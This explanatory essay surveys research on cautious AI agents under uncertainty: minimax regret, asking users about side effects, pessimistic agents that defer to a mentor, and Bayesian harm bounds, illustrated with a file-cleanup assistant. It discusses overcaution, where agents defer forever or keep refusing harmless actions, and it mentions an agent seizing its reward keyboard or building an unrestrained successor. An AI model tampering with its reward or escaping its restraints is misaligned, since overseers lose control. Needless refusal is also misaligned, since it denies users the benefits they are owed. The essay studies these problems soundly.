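A worst-case planner also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to every reward under one hypothesis doesn't change which action is best under that hypothesis, but it can change which action has the best worst case. In the table above, doing nothing is worth 0 whatever the user wants. If we measure value relative to archiving instead, doing nothing is worth −6 or +1, and asking is worth +3 or 0. The planner then rejects doing nothing and ranks asking equal to archiving.

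Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results with the robot's average experience in training, probably because the test maps still allowed similar routes. They expected the best reference point to vary with the situation. Minimax regret avoids having to choose one by comparing each action with the best available action under the same hypothesis, so any added constant cancels out.

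The cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was to ask the designer about whatever remains uncertain in the posterior. Their method also fails if no hypothesis is close to the true reward, which is likely if, for example, the features describe terrain only by its colour.

### Asking about side effects

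An agent may be uncertain about far more things than its user has time to discuss. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it isn't sure it may change. The agent treats the uncertain features as forbidden until the user permits a change.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve moving one of two boxes or opening a door, and the robot doesn't know if the user would mind. To find out what is worth asking about, it

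1. plans the best route as if every unknown change were allowed, and notes what that route would change;
2. forbids some of those changes, plans again and notes any new ones;
3. continues until it has tried every combination of the changes it has noted.

This leaves the carpet, the two boxes and one door. A third box and another door never matter, because no best route would affect them.

The robot may still have too many questions, so Zhang and colleagues let it ask once about k features. For each possible set of k features, it calculates how much worse off it could be, at most, than if it had asked about a different set. It then picks the set with the smallest maximum.

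The best pair of questions can leave out the best single question. Suppose the assistant has to free up disk space and will carry out only one of three plans. Compressing the photos is worth 6, compressing the mail is worth 5, and deleting both the old installers and the old backups is worth 9. The assistant needs permission for each item, and doing nothing is worth 0. If it may ask about one item, it should ask about the photos, because the most it can miss is the 5 from the mail. If it may ask about two, it should ask about the installers and the backups, because the most it can miss is then the 6 from the photos. If it asked about the photos and the mail instead, it could miss the 9.

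Any item stays off limits if the assistant didn't ask about it or the user refused permission. Safety therefore doesn't depend on choosing good questions, so designers can approximate the choice when an exact calculation takes too long. In 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten carpets, the method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search. A faster method that built its question one piece at a time did nearly as well when k was small, but fell behind when there were many more relevant carpets than the assistant could ask about.

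This assumes that a safe plan exists. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* covers cases where the agent knows of no safe plan and tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Both methods also need a complete list of features. If the assistant has no feature for another program's use of a file, it can't forbid itself from breaking that program.

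### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, wanted an agent that would avoid disasters nobody had thought to list. Their agent has a mentor and a large set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. At every step it

1. takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed level β;
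2. finds the plan with the best worst case among those models, and calls its expected reward in that case the pessimistic value;
3. draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world;
4. lets the mentor act if this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero, and otherwise follows its own plan.

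In the old-files example, if β is below 0.9, the assistant considers only the hypothesis that the user wants the files deleted. It deletes them without consulting anyone, because no mentor could do better if that hypothesis is true. If β is 0.9 or more, the assistant considers both hypotheses and leaves the files alone unless it hands over to a mentor. With rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a random amount between 0 and 2, as in one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, it would initially hand over only about one folder in 50.

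#### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability that it hands over to the mentor falls to zero. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's true policy. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time instead of simply copying the mentor.

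#### Respecting precedent

According to the second theorem, for any event that has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause it unless the mentor causes it first.

To see why, suppose that one world-model makes exactly the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. The evidence can't separate the two models while the event remains untried. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps considering the second model, under which any plan that immediately causes the event is worth nothing. It chooses something else, or lets the mentor act if every plan is worth nothing. The probability that this protection holds for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

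1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world-model and c is the probability of the disastrous model relative to it.

Suppose w is 1 per cent and c is one in 1,000. To guarantee the result with 99 per cent probability, the designers must set β to within one ten-millionth of 1. If the mentor first acts alone for long enough to raise w to 90 per cent, β must be within about one hundred-thousandth of 1.

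The theorem requires only that some program could detect the disaster within certain limits on time and memory, and that the mentor never causes it. The designers don't have to define the disaster or recognise it. Once the mentor has deleted one folder, though, the theorem no longer rules out the assistant deleting folders in general. "Deleting the only copy of a thesis" is still unprecedented, but detecting it takes a more complicated program, so β has to be higher.

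Cohen and Hutter also suggest informally that pessimism could discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose the agent can't tell whether its reward is the operators' satisfaction or whatever number someone types on a keyboard. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out, but a pessimistic one would consider that doing so would earn very little if the reward is the operators' satisfaction.

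#### The price of enough pessimism

Nobody could run this agent with a rich set of hypotheses, and its theorems don't limit how long it takes to match the mentor. Cohen has acknowledged that an agent pessimistic enough to be trusted might always defer to its mentor, and so be useless. The theorem that deferral eventually dies out doesn't rule this out in practice, because "eventually" could be far longer than anyone would run the agent.

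Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a simpler design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and up to L to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and at random times so the agent can learn from the mentor's actions. Over T steps, the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor in only about T^(2/3) of them.

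The agent is never the first to cause an event if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit in K therefore doubles the required L. Ebtekar and Cohen's upper limit on the expected number of safety takeovers is proportional to L, so it doubles too.

The random takeovers also become less frequent only slowly. With the schedule in the proof and a discount factor of 0.9, mentors would still control about a fifth of all steps after a million steps, and about 3 per cent after a billion. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never reach results that its mentors couldn't achieve. It might also build a successor without these restraints.

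### What caution gives up

The loss from a cautious rule is easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. If an assistant leaves every folder alone, no one complains about a missing file, but each time the user misses the benefit that asking or archiving would have brought.

Caution can also become permanent. The argument behind the precedent theorem works because an untried action produces no evidence against the model in which it is disastrous, and this is true even when the action is harmless. If the assistant worries that a new compression tool might corrupt files and refuses to try it even on a copy, it will have the same worry a year later unless a mentor tries the tool or evidence comes from some other source.

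#### Which hypotheses to admit

The cautious rules don't guarantee cautious behaviour. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the law requires the user to destroy the files tonight, and that keeping any copy would lose 500. If the assistant can't ask, deleting has a worst case of −200, while archiving and doing nothing both have a worst case of −500. Deleting also has a largest regret of 200, compared with 510 for the other two. Under both cautious rules, the assistant would delete the files because of a hypothesis that is almost certainly false. Archiving still has the highest expected value, about 4.8.

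Dropping unlikely hypotheses would solve this problem, but it would be dangerous if one of them were true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, weigh each hypothesis instead. They compare the problem to a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory. Averaging the members' estimates could miss a danger that only the correct member sees, while always accepting the highest estimate gives the least plausible member a veto. Their method finds the hypothesis for which

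posterior probability × predicted probability of harm

is highest, and uses that hypothesis's prediction of harm as the estimate. If the estimate is above a set limit, the agent may not take the action. With enough independent data, the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, provided that the true hypothesis had some probability to begin with.

Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, and any action has a 1 per cent chance of serious harm even when it is what the user wants. For deletion, the hypothesis that the user wants the files kept has the highest product, 0.1 × 1, so the estimated chance of serious harm is 100 per cent and the method forbids deletion. For archiving, the leading hypothesis has a product of about 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, which is larger than the legal hypothesis's 0.001 × 1, so the estimate is 1 per cent and the method allows archiving. The assistant can then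 choose the permitted action with the highest expected value. This keeps most of the benefit that the worst-case rule gives up, but someone has to decide what counts as serious harm, and a hypothesis missing from the list still has no influence.

### Planning with structured hypotheses

In the simplest bandit problems, the options are unrelated, and the agent can learn about one only by trying it. That is a poor model of most dangers. A capable agent can use related knowledge and safe tests, just as someone who has never seen lava but knows about fire can feel the heat, notice the glow and throw in a twig before going closer.

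Human values have this kind of structure too. If the assistant knows that the user is self-employed, it can infer that old invoices probably matter without ever deleting one. It can check when someone last opened a folder, search the user's mail for references to it, or ask about one invoice and apply the answer to the rest. These tests put no files at risk, and they depend on hypotheses that connect one folder to another.

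Such tests help because the 10 per cent chance that the user wants the files kept reflects the assistant's ignorance, which the tests can reduce. Learning more about the user's wishes would not reduce a 10 per cent chance of a disk failing at random during the move.

Structured hypotheses don't remove the need for caution. An agent that compares many options tends to pick those whose value it has overestimated, a problem known as the optimiser's curse. Suppose the assistant examines 1,000 folders, and the evidence about each supports a 95 per cent probability that the user wants it deleted. The assistant's estimates are slightly noisy, and for 50 folders it estimates 99 per cent. It deletes those 50, expecting to gain 7.9 from each. The true expected value of deleting each folder is −0.5, compared with about 5.7 for archiving it. The assistant can guard against this by using a cautious estimate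 of each probability and by looking for more evidence about the folders that seem safest to delete.
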